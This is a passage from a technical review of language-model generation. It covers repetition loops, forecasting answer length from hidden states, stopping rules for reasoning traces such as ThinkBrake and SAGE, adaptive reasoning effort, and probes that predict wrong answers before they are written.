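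These passages started in a loop, so they do not show how often models enter one. To measure that, Chen and Wang let models write freely, with the developers' recommended settings and a limit of 3,000 tokens. Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of its answers to requests for structured output, such as tables and logs, and in none of its prose. Llama-3.1-8B looped in 16% of its structured output and 7% of its prose.

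Truncation caused only some of these loops. Of 360 structured answers per model, 59 from Qwen and 54 from Llama looped until they reached the token limit. Removing truncation but keeping the temperature at 0.6 reduced these numbers only to 53 and 40, while also raising the temperature to 1 reduced them to 24 and 0. At low temperature, a model can still leave a loop but is unlikely to do so within 3,000 tokens. Penalizing repetition can also end loops. Across five models, 319 of 1,800 structured answers looped to the limit with the recommended settings. An existing repetition penalty reduced this to 150, and adding a second penalty, which grows each time the same continuation recurs, reduced it to zero.

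Loops are also common in reasoning traces at low temperature. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open models on AIME problems and counted a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. A small Qwen model looped in 76% of its responses and a larger one in 37%. Another small model looped in 30%, while the model whose outputs it was trained on looped in only 4%. Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to errors in learning, because a perfect copy would loop as rarely as the model it learned from.

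They describe one way such errors could cause loops. Suppose the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. If the student cannot distinguish the correct step from four others, it splits the 70% evenly among the five, giving each 14%. Restating the fact, still at 30%, is now the most probable choice, so greedy decoding picks it and may pick it again at the next step.

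More capable models loop less often on ordinary tasks. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both released in 2025, looped on about 5% of these problems and none of those in two ordinary benchmarks. The worst open model looped on 62% of the loop-prone problems and about 7% of the ordinary ones.

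Answers that end naturally are mostly free of loops. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, asked nine open models for texts of at least 2,000 words. At a temperature of 1, with most truncation methods, 90–93% of the texts had no lasting loop and stayed coherent throughout. In a separate test, they disabled the end token and forced ten models to write 16,000 tokens. Another language model rated the quality at about 5 out of 10 at the start and about 2.5 at the end. Models can therefore keep producing text long after they stop adding anything useful, and the end token normally prevents this.

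Hidden states also contain information about loops. Duan and colleagues trained classifiers that separated looping from normal text with more than 99% accuracy in two models, though a program that searches the text for repeated strings could do the same. A more informative finding is that the hidden states shift early in some loops, when the sentences differ in wording but keep returning to the same ideas. Duan and colleagues use this shift to predict a loop before the text starts to repeat.

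### Length before the first token

Predicting that an answer will end is different from predicting when it will end. If decoding is random, a forecast made before the first token can only give a range of likely lengths.

How much this matters depends on how spread out the possible lengths are. If h(t) is 0.01 at every step, even someone who knows this will misjudge the length of a single answer by about 69 tokens on average, though the average answer is only 100 tokens long. If the end token becomes likely only after a complete answer, most of the possible lengths lie close together, so a good forecast is possible.

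Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, tested how much of an answer researchers can predict from the hidden states. They used eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Four were base models, trained only to continue text, and the others were versions of the same models tuned to follow instructions. For each one they collected greedy answers and trained small probes to predict six attributes:

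- the length of the answer in tokens;
- the number of steps in a solution to a mathematics problem;
- the animal that the model will introduce into a story;
- the option it will choose on a multiple-choice question after a short explanation;
- whether its choice on a medical or science question will be right;
- whether it will take the correct side on a factual statement.

The predicted length and number of steps correlated strongly with the real values in the tuned models and more weakly in the base models. The probes predicted the other four attributes better than chance in both kinds of model. Probes trained on one dataset also worked on another, although less accurately. For example, Dong and colleagues trained length probes on UltraChat, a collection of conversations, and tested them on instructions from AlpacaEval. A probe that relied only on the topics in one dataset would be unlikely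 to transfer to another.

In a further test of models with up to 72 billion parameters, larger models gave better predictions than smaller ones in the same family, but size did not explain differences between families. Information about length and steps was strongest in the middle layers. The choice of animal or option was easiest to read in later layers, while information about correctness was spread fairly evenly across all but the first few layers.

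Dong and colleagues also followed two attributes through the answer: the choice of animal and whether a medical answer would be right. The probes were accurate at the start, less accurate in the middle and more accurate again near the end. They suggest that a model begins with an overall plan, concentrates on individual words in the middle and returns to the plan at the end. The information may also still be there in the middle but in a different form, which the same probe detects less well. Dong and colleagues did not test length this way, so the dip does not show that a model loses track of how long its answer will be.

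Two features of the data limit what the length result shows. The data exclude answers longer than 1,000 tokens, whose length may be the hardest to forecast. Both the training and test sets also include examples cut off partway through the answer, and scores on those examples do not measure what the model could forecast from the question alone.

### How much comes from the prompt

A probe can predict an answer's length without detecting any plan in the model. Anyone can tell from the prompt alone that "Reply with yes or no" leads to a short answer and "Write an essay on the French Revolution" leads to a long one. Hidden states represent the prompt in detail, so a probe may only have learned which requests lead to long answers. The appropriate surface baseline is therefore a predictor that is given the prompt but not the answering model's hidden states.

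Engineers have built such predictors because knowing which answers will be long helps a company schedule many requests on the same computers. *ELIS* (2025) bases its predictor on BGE, a separate model that turns text into lists of numbers. *OUTLETS* (2026) uses two small language models for comparison. One estimates the length directly, and the other assigns the answer to one of 50 ranges between 0 and 2,048 tokens.

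Separate predictors of this kind seem to forecast length less accurately than methods that use the answering model's own hidden states. *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (2026) reports this result and concludes that the hidden states already contain enough information to determine length.

However, the separate predictors are usually much smaller than the model whose answers they forecast. A large model's hidden states may encode that a short question needs a long proof when a small model's do not. The large model's states would then give a better forecast because they represent the question better, even if they contained nothing about a plan for its own answer. A stronger baseline would use the hidden states of another model of similar ability. If a model's own states predicted its answer lengths better than the other model's states did, this would be evidence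 that they contain information about its own answer. The evidence would be stronger still if they predicted how much longer or shorter its answer would be than the other model's answer to the same question.

### Length while writing

Predictions of an answer's length improve once part of the answer has been written. *Length Value Model* (2026) trained a predictor that can estimate the remaining length at every token. On 8,192 mathematics problems, its average error was 27% before the first token and 15% at about 108,000 points within the answers. An earlier method that used the answering model's internal states had errors of 33% and 27%, respectively.

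Part of the improvement could come from counting, since a predictor can subtract the number of tokens already written from the usual length. *How Much is Left?* (2026) compared a linear probe with statistical baselines to test whether hidden states contain information beyond such a count. For instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the probe's error on ordinary-language datasets was 57% to 88% of the baselines' error. The probe also did better than a forecast from the last token of the prompt, which suggests that the hidden states gain information about length as the model writes the answer.

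The probe's estimate of the remaining length also depended on the content of the text. When a model wrote "Wait", the estimate rose by more than 70 tokens on average, compared with a fall of 0.7 in the baseline. A count of the tokens written so far would not produce this rise. A change of mind usually means more work, and the hidden states reflected this as soon as the word appeared.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, tested separately for an advance plan and a running count. They generated answers to 100 prompts with Qwen2.5-7B and trained linear probes to predict each answer's length from the model's states at the answer's first and last tokens. Predicting length from the first token requires a forecast, and the probes began to succeed at around layer 10 of 28. At the last token the answer is complete, so a count is enough, and the probes already succeeded at layer 2.

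The result at the last token is easy to explain, because a transformer receives information about each token's position and so has a count available from the start. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) trained a probe to predict this count, the number of the current step. The count measures the length of the answer so far but doesn't show how much is left to write.

The result at the first token is weaker evidence of a plan than it seems. The prompts came from a benchmark and specified how many words to write, with targets from 128 to 512. If the model roughly followed these requests, the probe could succeed by detecting the requested length. Zhang and colleagues trained the probe to predict the actual length rather than the target, but this does not separate the two when they are correlated. A better test would be to request the same length every time and check whether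 the probe could still predict differences in the length of the answers.

### Stating and controlling length

Models are much worse at stating the length of an answer than probes are at predicting it. Dong and colleagues asked models to estimate their answer lengths in tokens and compared the estimates with the lengths of greedy answers collected earlier. For base models the correlation was close to zero, even when the prompt included examples with the correct lengths. Most tuned models did only slightly better. Confusing tokens with words does not explain the weak correlations, because they depended only on how the estimates ranked the answers, and a model that counted words would still rank a long answer above a short one.

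The comparison puts the models at somewhat of a disadvantage, because a probe learns from many answers with known lengths, while the models had at most a few examples. The models also gave their estimates in a separate run, with an instruction that was absent when they wrote the original answers. *OUTLETS* uses a different prompt, in which the model writes its estimate on the first line and then answers. But the estimate then becomes part of the context, and the model can make it accurate by writing to that length.

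Training can improve a model's control over length. Zhang and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B according to how close its answers came to the requested length, so an answer of 150 words to a request for 200 scored 0.75 out of 1. They also trained it to count the words in its own finished answers. On the benchmark they used, this training reduced the model's average miss from 31% of the requested length to 11%.

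Training four models only to count had almost no effect on how well they kept to a requested length. When they were then trained with the reward, they scored about four points out of 100 higher on average than with the reward alone. A model can therefore get better at judging the length of a finished text but not use that ability when it writes until it is also trained with the reward.

There is also some direct evidence, from one model and one kind of problem, that information about length in the hidden states affects when a model stops. *How Much is Left?* pushed the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B along the direction its probe had found. Pushing one way made answers to school mathematics problems longer, and pushing the other way made them shorter. As in other experiments of this kind, the push may have affected length through a different mechanism from the one the model normally uses, for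 example by making the model less likely to commit to an answer.

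## Whether reasoning models know when they have thought enough

A reasoning trace ends when the model closes it or when it reaches a token limit, but neither guarantees a good stopping point. A trace that stops too early leaves the problem only partly solved, while one that runs too long wastes tokens and may replace a right answer with a wrong one. If a model wrote exactly 3,000 tokens of reasoning for every problem, its reasoning length would be perfectly predictable, but it would still stop in the wrong place most of the time.

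### The end-of-thinking token

Many open reasoning models write their trace between two special tokens. The second, the end-of-thinking token, works like the end token, except that the model then writes its final answer.

Researchers can also insert the end-of-thinking token to cut a trace short, but the model does not always stop reasoning. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, tried two methods of cutting traces short on four open models and counted how often a model carried on and later wrote an end-of-thinking token of its own. On average across five benchmarks, two of the models did this in 1% to 3% of answers, while QwQ-32B did it in 34% with one method and 23% with the other. The text between the two tokens contained phrases such as "Wait" and looked like ordinary reasoning.

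Koh and colleagues examined one model more closely. It never continued reasoning after an end-of-thinking token it had chosen itself, but it did so in about 40% of cases when they inserted the token early enough to remove more than nine tenths of the trace. Making later tokens attend more strongly to the inserted token stopped most of this continued reasoning. Accuracy then fell from 92% to 80% on the 99 affected mathematics problems, which suggests that some of this reasoning was useful, although accuracy rose by three points on the other 401.

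### How much reasoning follows the answer

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, measured how far into a reasoning trace the right answer first appears. They divided the number of the first correct step by the total number of steps, and called the result the ratio of the first correct step. A trace that ends as soon as it reaches the answer scores 1. In one example, a model reached the answer after 500 tokens and wrote another 452 before it stopped. Three models wrote further steps after the answer in more than half of the samples, and the most capable of the three did little better than the others. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that five other models wrote 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer.

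These tokens may still be useful. The researchers find the first correct step by searching the trace for an answer they already know, which the model cannot do. When that answer first appears, it may be a guess or one of several candidates. Checking it can be worthwhile even if it doesn't change, as when a student substitutes a solution back into an equation.

### Searching for confident paths

Huang and colleagues argue that models have a better sense of when to stop than their ordinary output suggests. To bring it out, they replaced sampling with a search that develops several traces at once. With a width of four, the search works as follows:

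1. It extends each of four partial traces with each of its eight most probable next tokens, which gives 32 candidates.
2. It scores each candidate by its average log-probability, the mean of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. The score is 0 if every token was certain and more negative the less probable they were.
3. It keeps the four best candidates and repeats.
4. It stops when the end-of-thinking token appears among the eight options for one of the traces, and the model then writes its answer greedily.

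On 100 competition problems from MATH-500, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.84 with random sampling and used 3,419 tokens on average. With the search, it scored 0.92 and used 2,609. A variant that ranked candidates only by the probability of their latest token stopped sooner, at 2,129 tokens, but scored 0.79.

The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the search. The random baseline used a temperature of 1 and no truncation, so it could sample improbable tokens that truncated sampling removes. Elsewhere in the paper, the same model scores 91.6% on all 500 problems without the search, though with longer answers. The variant that looked only at the latest token also recovered most of the gain once it ignored end-of-thinking tokens outside the top four. It then scored 0.89, again with 2,609 tokens.

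Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models "implicitly know" when to stop and that sampling obscures this. But they measure confidence as an average over the whole path, which the last token hardly affects. Suppose a trace of 500 tokens has an average log-probability of −0.100, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.905 per token. Adding an end-of-thinking token with a probability of 0.05 changes the average to −0.106, or 0.900 per token. The path's average confidence is still high, but plain sampling would stop there only one time in twenty. Huang and colleagues also report that the next-token probability of stopping can be low on the paths their search finds.

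The experiment shows that the model's probabilities help to identify short traces that lead to right answers. But this information comes from comparing several traces, which a model writing a single trace doesn't do. The search may also be better at choosing a good path than at choosing when to stop. It could still find short traces that way, because a direct path to the solution contains no mistakes to repair.

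### SAGE and training on its traces

Searching token by token is slow, so Huang and colleagues built a version called SAGE (Self-Aware Guided Efficient Reasoning) that searches over whole reasoning steps. It samples several possible next steps for each partial trace, keeps the traces with the highest average log-probability, and finishes when a step ends with the end-of-thinking token.

They then used SAGE in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. In SAGE-RL, the model writes eight answers to each problem, two using SAGE and six by ordinary sampling, and training makes the more successful ones more likely. After training, the model needs no search. On the full MATH-500 set, the 7-billion-parameter model improved from 91.6% to 93.0%, while its answers shrank from 3,871 tokens to 2,141. The same training without SAGE gave 92.0% and 3,219 tokens. For Qwen3-8B, a stronger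 model, the benefit was mostly shorter answers. On AIME 2025, they shrank from 18,342 tokens to 10,052, while accuracy fell from 67.3% to 66.6%.

The two extra traces per problem clearly helped, since nothing else differed between the two kinds of training. The result is weaker evidence about what information the models had before training, because the rewards indicated which answers were right.

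### ThinkBrake

Another method uses the next-token probability of stopping directly. Song, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkBrake*, compare two probabilities at the end of every sentence in the trace: that of the end-of-thinking token and that of the most probable other token. Their rule inserts the end-of-thinking token when

log(P(top token) / P(end-of-thinking token)) ≤ τ

The threshold τ is 0.1 for most models, so the rule stops the trace once the end-of-thinking token is at least 90% as probable as the most probable other token. Suppose "Wait" has a probability of 0.40 and the end-of-thinking token 0.37. The logarithm of 0.40/0.37 is 0.08, which is below 0.1, so the trace ends, although greedy decoding would have continued. If the end-of-thinking token had a probability of 0.30, the logarithm would be 0.29 and the trace would continue.

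The ratio matters when the model is unsure what to write next. If the top token has a probability of 0.03 and the end-of-thinking token 0.01, the margin is 1.10 and reasoning continues. The plain difference is 0.02, so a rule that stopped at the first case's difference of 0.03 would stop here too. Song and colleagues tested a difference-based rule on AIME problems with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, and it scored 30% to 35%, against 62% to 67% for ThinkBrake.

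Averaged over six mathematics and science benchmarks, ThinkBrake shortened the traces of every model, and accuracy changed little in four of the six:

| Model | Accuracy, full trace | Accuracy, ThinkBrake | Change in reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 83.7% | 79.7% | −26.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.3% | 77.4% | −18.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.7% | 82.0% | −15.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.4% | 82.6% | −8.2% |
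| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 64.9% | 63.2% | −30.0% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 72.8% | 72.7% | −13.5% |

So the probability of stopping carries some information about whether more reasoning is needed, but its scale differs between models. For Phi-4-Reasoning, the best threshold was 2.5, which ends a trace when the end-of-thinking token is only a twelfth as probable as the competing token.

The losses for Qwen3-4B-Thinking came mostly from hard problems. Its accuracy fell from 77.1% to 67.2% on AIME 2024 and from 76.2% to 62.8% on AIME 2025. Song and colleagues suggest that the model reached the right answer and then went wrong as it kept reasoning, before ThinkBrake stopped it. They do not think ThinkBrake stopped too early, because its traces were longer on average than those of an ideal stopping rule with access to the right answer.

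That explanation does not account for the drop. Until ThinkBrake stops the model, its reasoning is the same as in an ordinary run, so it would become confused just as often without ThinkBrake. The lost accuracy must come from cutting off reasoning that would have reached the right answer or returned to it. Averages can also hide such losses, because a rule may stop too late on some problems and too early on others. Song and colleagues acknowledge that ThinkBrake may stop early when a model is "confidently wrong".

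### Stopping too late and stopping too early

Deciding whether to stop reasoning requires comparing the chance that an answer given now would be right with the chance that the eventual answer will be. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, point out that forecasting whether the eventual answer will be right is not enough. Two reasoning traces may both have a 50% chance of ending correctly, but if an answer given now would be right 75% of the time in one and 25% in the other, only the first should stop.

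They measured this difference in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. At 379 points where the model already had the right answer to a MATH-500 problem, they had it continue from that text four times. At 348 of the 379 points, it kept the right answer all four times. Continuing reduced accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, and most of the losses came from a few problems.

Later reasoning could also correct errors. Zhou and colleagues inserted a false correction at 90 of these points. When the model was forced to answer immediately afterwards, it was right only 32% of the time, but when it went on reasoning, its final answer was right 94% of the time. Much of the text that the first-correct-step ratio counts as redundant may therefore protect the answer from errors.

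Researchers often cite the low accuracy of long traces as evidence that overthinking does harm. Zhou and colleagues show that long traces can be less accurate even when no answer gets worse, because traces on easy problems finish early and those that remain are mostly on hard ones. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among the 1.5-billion-parameter model's unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points. The traces still running improved by 8.5 points, but the average lost 16.8 points because the traces that had finished, which were mostly correct, were no longer counted.

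#### What perfect stopping could gain

Estimates of the benefit of perfect stopping vary widely. Song and colleagues gained 8 points on average by inserting the end-of-thinking token at every sentence boundary, then using the correct answer to choose the best stopping point. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) reports a rise from 55.8% to 77.9% for Qwen3 on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Zhou and colleagues found gains of only 1.8 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter model.

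Part of the disagreement may come from luck. A model that guessed independently among four options at ten points would be right at least once 94% of the time, and a rule that uses the correct answer would count this as a success. Zhou and colleagues checked only every 512 tokens, on problems whose answers are hard to guess, so lucky guesses should affect their estimate less. Their estimate applies to small models and competition mathematics.

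#### Practical stopping rules

Existing rules for stopping a model's reasoning without knowing the right answer tend to stop it too early. In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replayed ten methods on the same traces from five open models. Premature stopping was the main failure for most methods in the two models whose failures they analysed. DEER, one of the better methods, stops when a trial answer looks confident. On mathematics and science, gpt-oss-20b scored 82.4% with full traces and 77.3% with DEER. On tests of factual accuracy, DEER lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score to 46.5%, below the 52.4% it reached with no reasoning.

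Asking the model directly did not solve the problem. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) introduces a method in which the model judges whether its reasoning so far is sufficient. When Nguyen and colleagues tested a variant of this method, it lowered Qwen3.5-9B's mathematics and science score from 82.1% to 53.9%.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that correct answers are less stable outside mathematics. For one model, later attempts from the same trace failed after an earlier success less than 2% of the time on MATH-500 but 21% of the time on HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark. Some of these reversals are random, because each attempt samples a new answer. When the researchers sampled eight answers at each of many random stopping points, accuracy still dropped from earlier to later points by slightly more than chance would explain, by 1.2 percentage points on average.

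Stopping a model's reasoning early may leave even a correct answer with less support. When another language model rated how well the reasoning supported correct answers, it scored the shortened reasoning lower than the full traces in 63 of 64 comparisons.

### Adaptive effort in commercial models

Current commercial models decide how much to reason, within limits that the user can adjust. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Steering thinking*, Claude assesses each request and may skip reasoning altogether. Users choose an effort level from low to max, which acts as "soft guidance", and no level guarantees any reasoning. OpenAI offers similar settings and says that at every level its models use more tokens on complex tasks than on simple ones.

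Developers implement these effort levels in different ways. According to *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), gpt-oss learned to follow effort keywords, Kimi K3 was penalized in training for exceeding a token budget, and Qwen3's reasoning is interrupted from outside. A model's behavior is evidence about whether it can judge how much reasoning a task needs only if the model itself decides when to stop at a given effort level.

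Some evidence suggests that reasoning models can tell when they have thought enough. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on puzzles of increasing size. For puzzle types that should, in theory, need more reasoning as they grow, the model's token count rose in proportion to puzzle size and its accuracy stayed close to perfect. For easier types, it used far fewer tokens, and the count often levelled off as the puzzles grew.

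Models can instead put less effort into problems beyond their ability. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 101,700 tokens on the easiest level and 73,900 on the hardest. It interprets the drop as the model giving up sooner on individual lines of reasoning. That may be sensible when a problem is hopeless, but token counts alone cannot show whether a problem was hopeless.

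Models also differ greatly in how often they skip reasoning. On the computer-use tasks in *CLASHarness* (2026), Claude Opus 5 used no reasoning tokens in 95% of its calls at low effort and 76% at high effort. GPT-5.6 Terra did so in less than 1% of its calls at every effort level. Many steps in these tasks are routine, so skipping reasoning is not necessarily a mistake.

A case from April 2026 connects skipped reasoning with hallucination. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained of worse answers after the company introduced adaptive reasoning in February and lowered the default effort in March. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, read five transcripts from one user and posted his findings on Hacker News as bcherny. The effort setting was high throughout. Claude produced no reasoning in the turns where it invented details, including a software version and part of a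 code identifier, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny attributed this to adaptive reasoning "under-allocating" effort and suggested switching that feature off.

Five transcripts from a dissatisfied user cannot establish the cause. After switching adaptive reasoning off, one person reported a large improvement, but the user who supplied the transcripts still got poor results. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* later traced the wider complaints to three other changes. One was the lower default effort, which the company called "the wrong tradeoff" and reversed. Still, a model that judged a question easy when it lacked the facts to answer it would be expected to produce the pattern Cherny described. The model decides to skip reasoning before it writes the answer, so a wrong decision also removes the reasoning in which it might have noticed the error.

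## Whether a model's states predict a wrong answer before it is written

A model that adjusts how much it reasons has to make that choice before it has an answer to check. To choose well, it must predict whether a quick answer would be right. Probes can make this prediction from the model's hidden states, but they may succeed just by detecting that a question is hard. The states may also contain information about the model's own coming answer, such as whether it has recalled the fact it needs.

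### Training a model to predict what it knows

In an early Anthropic study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and trained models to predict, from the question alone, how often they would be right. They called this prediction P(IK), the probability that "I know". On new trivia questions, a model with 52 billion parameters reached an AUROC of 0.864. Without further training, it scored 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.624 on school mathematics problems, and its probabilities were poorly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks.

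P(IK) also changed with information in the context. The model estimated an 18% chance of correctly answering a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. The estimate rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question.

Kadavath and colleagues noted that a model might only be learning how hard questions are in general. They tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly. One model's average P(IK) was 46% on the questions only it got right and 41% on those only the other got right. For the other model, the figures were 48% and 41%. So the predictions contained a little information specific to each model. The training also adjusted the whole model, so the results show what a model can learn to predict. Most later researchers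 leave the model unchanged and fit a probe to its states.

### Forecasts from the question alone

Such probes usually read the model's hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Dong and colleagues' probes predicted better than chance whether medical answers would be right, and some other probes score much higher. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for predicting whether a model's first attempt at a programming task would pass its tests. Prompt length alone reached 0.657, but the researchers had removed its linear contribution from the hidden states, so the probe did not depend on length in any simple way. However, length is a crude measure of difficulty, and an experienced programmer could probably also guess from the task descriptions which attempts would fail.

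In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) measured difficulty for students and for a model separately, using about 4,000 questions from American school mathematics competitions with student results. They trained probes on the model's states to predict either how hard students found a question or how often the model solved it. The predictions of student difficulty had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with the true values, where 1 is a perfect ordering. For the model's own success rate, the correlation was only 0.40 to 0.64. The states therefore contained clearer information about what people find hard than about what the model would get wrong. The weaker signal still predicted the model's failures better than the student ratings did.

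The probe predicted wrong answers less well when the model reasoned for longer. When GPT-OSS-20B moved from low to high reasoning effort, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe reached 0.76, so some of the information was probably still there in a different form. On programming problems, a classifier that used only the words of the question came close to the probe for two models (0.86 against 0.91 and 0.84 against 0.90) and did slightly better than the probe for a third.

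A probe can score well on a mix of easy and hard questions just by detecting difficulty. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) reports that a probe predicted whether Qwen3-8B would answer correctly with an AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens of reasoning. Half of the problems were easy and half hard, and the model solved 85% of the easy ones and 32% of the hard ones. Predicting from this split alone would give an AUROC of about 0.77. Within the two halves, the probe scored 0.77 and 0.72, so it detected more than the split, but it may still have been detecting difficulty, which also varies within each half. David also stopped all answers at 512 tokens, when 566 of the 1,500 were unfinished. Most of these probably counted as wrong, so the probe could also have improved its score by predicting which answers would be long.

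#### Old facts, new facts and refusals

Trivia test sets have a similar problem. They often combine well-known facts with events that happened after a model's training data ends, so a probe can predict errors by detecting a recent date. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) added obscure older questions, such as who won the Best Actor Oscar at the 1968 ceremony. Models often get these wrong although the answer was probably in their training data. Kazei also compared each probe with the best of four predictors based on the question's wording, its subject, its expected difficulty, and simple measurements such as its length.

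By this standard, the hidden states of Qwen3-1.7B improved the accuracy of the forecast by at most 3 percentage points, which is within the noise. The states of Llama 3.2 3B added 21 to 25 points on two other trivia datasets, and most of the probe's advantage remained when Kazei applied it to a dataset it had not been fitted on.

Size does not seem to explain the contrast, because a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters did about as well as the smaller one. Kazei points to a stage in Llama 3's training that taught it to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. The published reports on the other two model families describe no such stage. A comparison of three families cannot establish this explanation, but if it is right, the information comes partly from training and developers could strengthen it.

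The states before the first token also contain information about whether the model will answer at all. A probe predicted whether the model would refuse or answer wrongly more accurately than the best question-based predictor, by 7 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16 points for Gemma 2 2B. The probe predicts the model's behaviour, which may not reflect the information it has learned. All 147 refusals by Qwen3-1.7B were on questions about events after its training data ended. It refused none of the obscure older questions, though it got two thirds of them wrong. It seems to have refused because of the date in the question rather than a failure to recall something.

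### When the answer itself becomes readable

Predicting whether an answer will be right does not require knowing the answer. Someone good at arithmetic can be confident of multiplying 37 by 48 correctly while having no idea yet what the product is. Researchers have therefore studied separately when the answer itself appears in a model's states.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, built a probe called Tele-Lens that uses a hidden state to predict a token, such as the letter of the final answer. The probe passes the hidden state through a small trained network and then through the model's own output step. They applied it along whole reasoning traces on 12 tasks, from general knowledge to logic puzzles. They used two models, Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had trained on these tasks so that its planning would be about as good as could be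 expected.

The clearest result is on Parity, where the models must determine whether a given digit occurs an even or an odd number of times in a sequence. They count through the sequence in their reasoning. With one digit left to count, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.51 in both models, which is about chance. Right after the last digit, the probability was 0.94 in Qwen3-32B and 0.97 in the trained model. On Cycle, where the models must determine whether two points in a network are connected, the probe could likewise read the answer only after the reasoning had traced a complete path or loop.

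#### A fixed amount of computation per token

This is what we would expect from how transformers work. A model makes one pass through a fixed number of layers for each token, so it can carry out only a limited number of dependent steps in that pass. Counting through a sequence takes as many steps as the sequence is long, which the model can manage only by writing the count down and continuing from there. Parity is an extreme case because changing one digit can reverse the answer, so a rough impression of the sequence doesn't help. Without a reasoning trace, the models' answers to Parity and Cycle were close to random.

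If this explanation is right, answers should get harder to read in advance as they need more steps. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, found this pattern with small problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". They trained probes to read the value of each letter from the states of Qwen2.5-7B, and took the best accuracy at any point before the reasoning began:

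| Calculations needed to find the value | Accuracy before reasoning |
|---|---|
| None, because the question states it | 100% |
| One | 36–51% |
| Two or three | 17–23% |

During reasoning, the probes read each value the solution needed with at least 94% accuracy. Nine models gave similar results on a two-step problem. Before reasoning, the probes for six of these models had almost exactly the same accuracy, about 18%, which suggests that they were only guessing the most common digit.

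Limited computation does not explain everything. With one digit left in Parity, the running count is already in the text and finishing it takes a single step, but the probe still finds nothing. The model probably computes a result only when needed, since its training does not require it to do so earlier. Consistent with this, Kudo and colleagues found that when a problem included a letter that did not affect the answer, no probe read the letter's value with more than 44% accuracy at any point.

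Banerjee and colleagues are therefore right that a model often does not have its answer when it starts to write. This is because a model can do only a limited amount of computation per token, and writing out its reasoning overcomes that limit. Errors can still be predictable before the model has its answer. The models almost always solved the problems Kudo and colleagues gave them, so anyone could have predicted that an answer would be right before its value could be read from the model's states.

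#### Easier questions

On CommonsenseQA and MMLU, whose questions depend more on knowledge or common sense, the accuracy of the Tele-Lens probe jumped within the first few tokens of reasoning. Xu and colleagues describe this early signal as a vague gist of the answer and not a plan, because on almost every task the probe's early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it had to respond without reasoning. If the model had already worked out the answer, the probe's predictions should have been at least as accurate as those answers, although the probe may have missed some of the information in the hidden states.

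The gist was still good enough for deciding when reasoning is unnecessary. Xu and colleagues let Qwen3-32B write five tokens of reasoning, then switched to a direct answer if the probe's confidence was already high. This cut the reasoning short on 16% of the CommonsenseQA questions, 12% of the MMLU questions and none of the Parity problems, and average accuracy fell by only 0.03 points.

### The first 48 tokens of reasoning

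Between the question and the answer lies the reasoning, where a forecast can draw on how the work is going. Kirin's older test did not isolate such forecasts, because 56% of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion in the text the probe read. The version of the paper from November 2026 replaces it with a test that excludes such cases, and the design is a good model for others:

1. A program flags any text that already states a conclusion, for example "the statement is True".
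2. The probe reads the longest opening in which at least three quarters of the training answers state no conclusion. This came to 48 tokens, and choosing it did not require knowing which answers were right.
3. The test leaves out the remaining answers that do state a conclusion within those tokens.
4. Kirin fixed the program and all thresholds before generating the data, and the analysis before looking at any of it.

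The model was Ouro-RLTT, which has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its layers four times for every token. In each puzzle, it had to decide from some facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or impossible to determine. On 412 answers, 45 of them wrong, the probe reached the AUROC of 0.758 mentioned earlier, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities.

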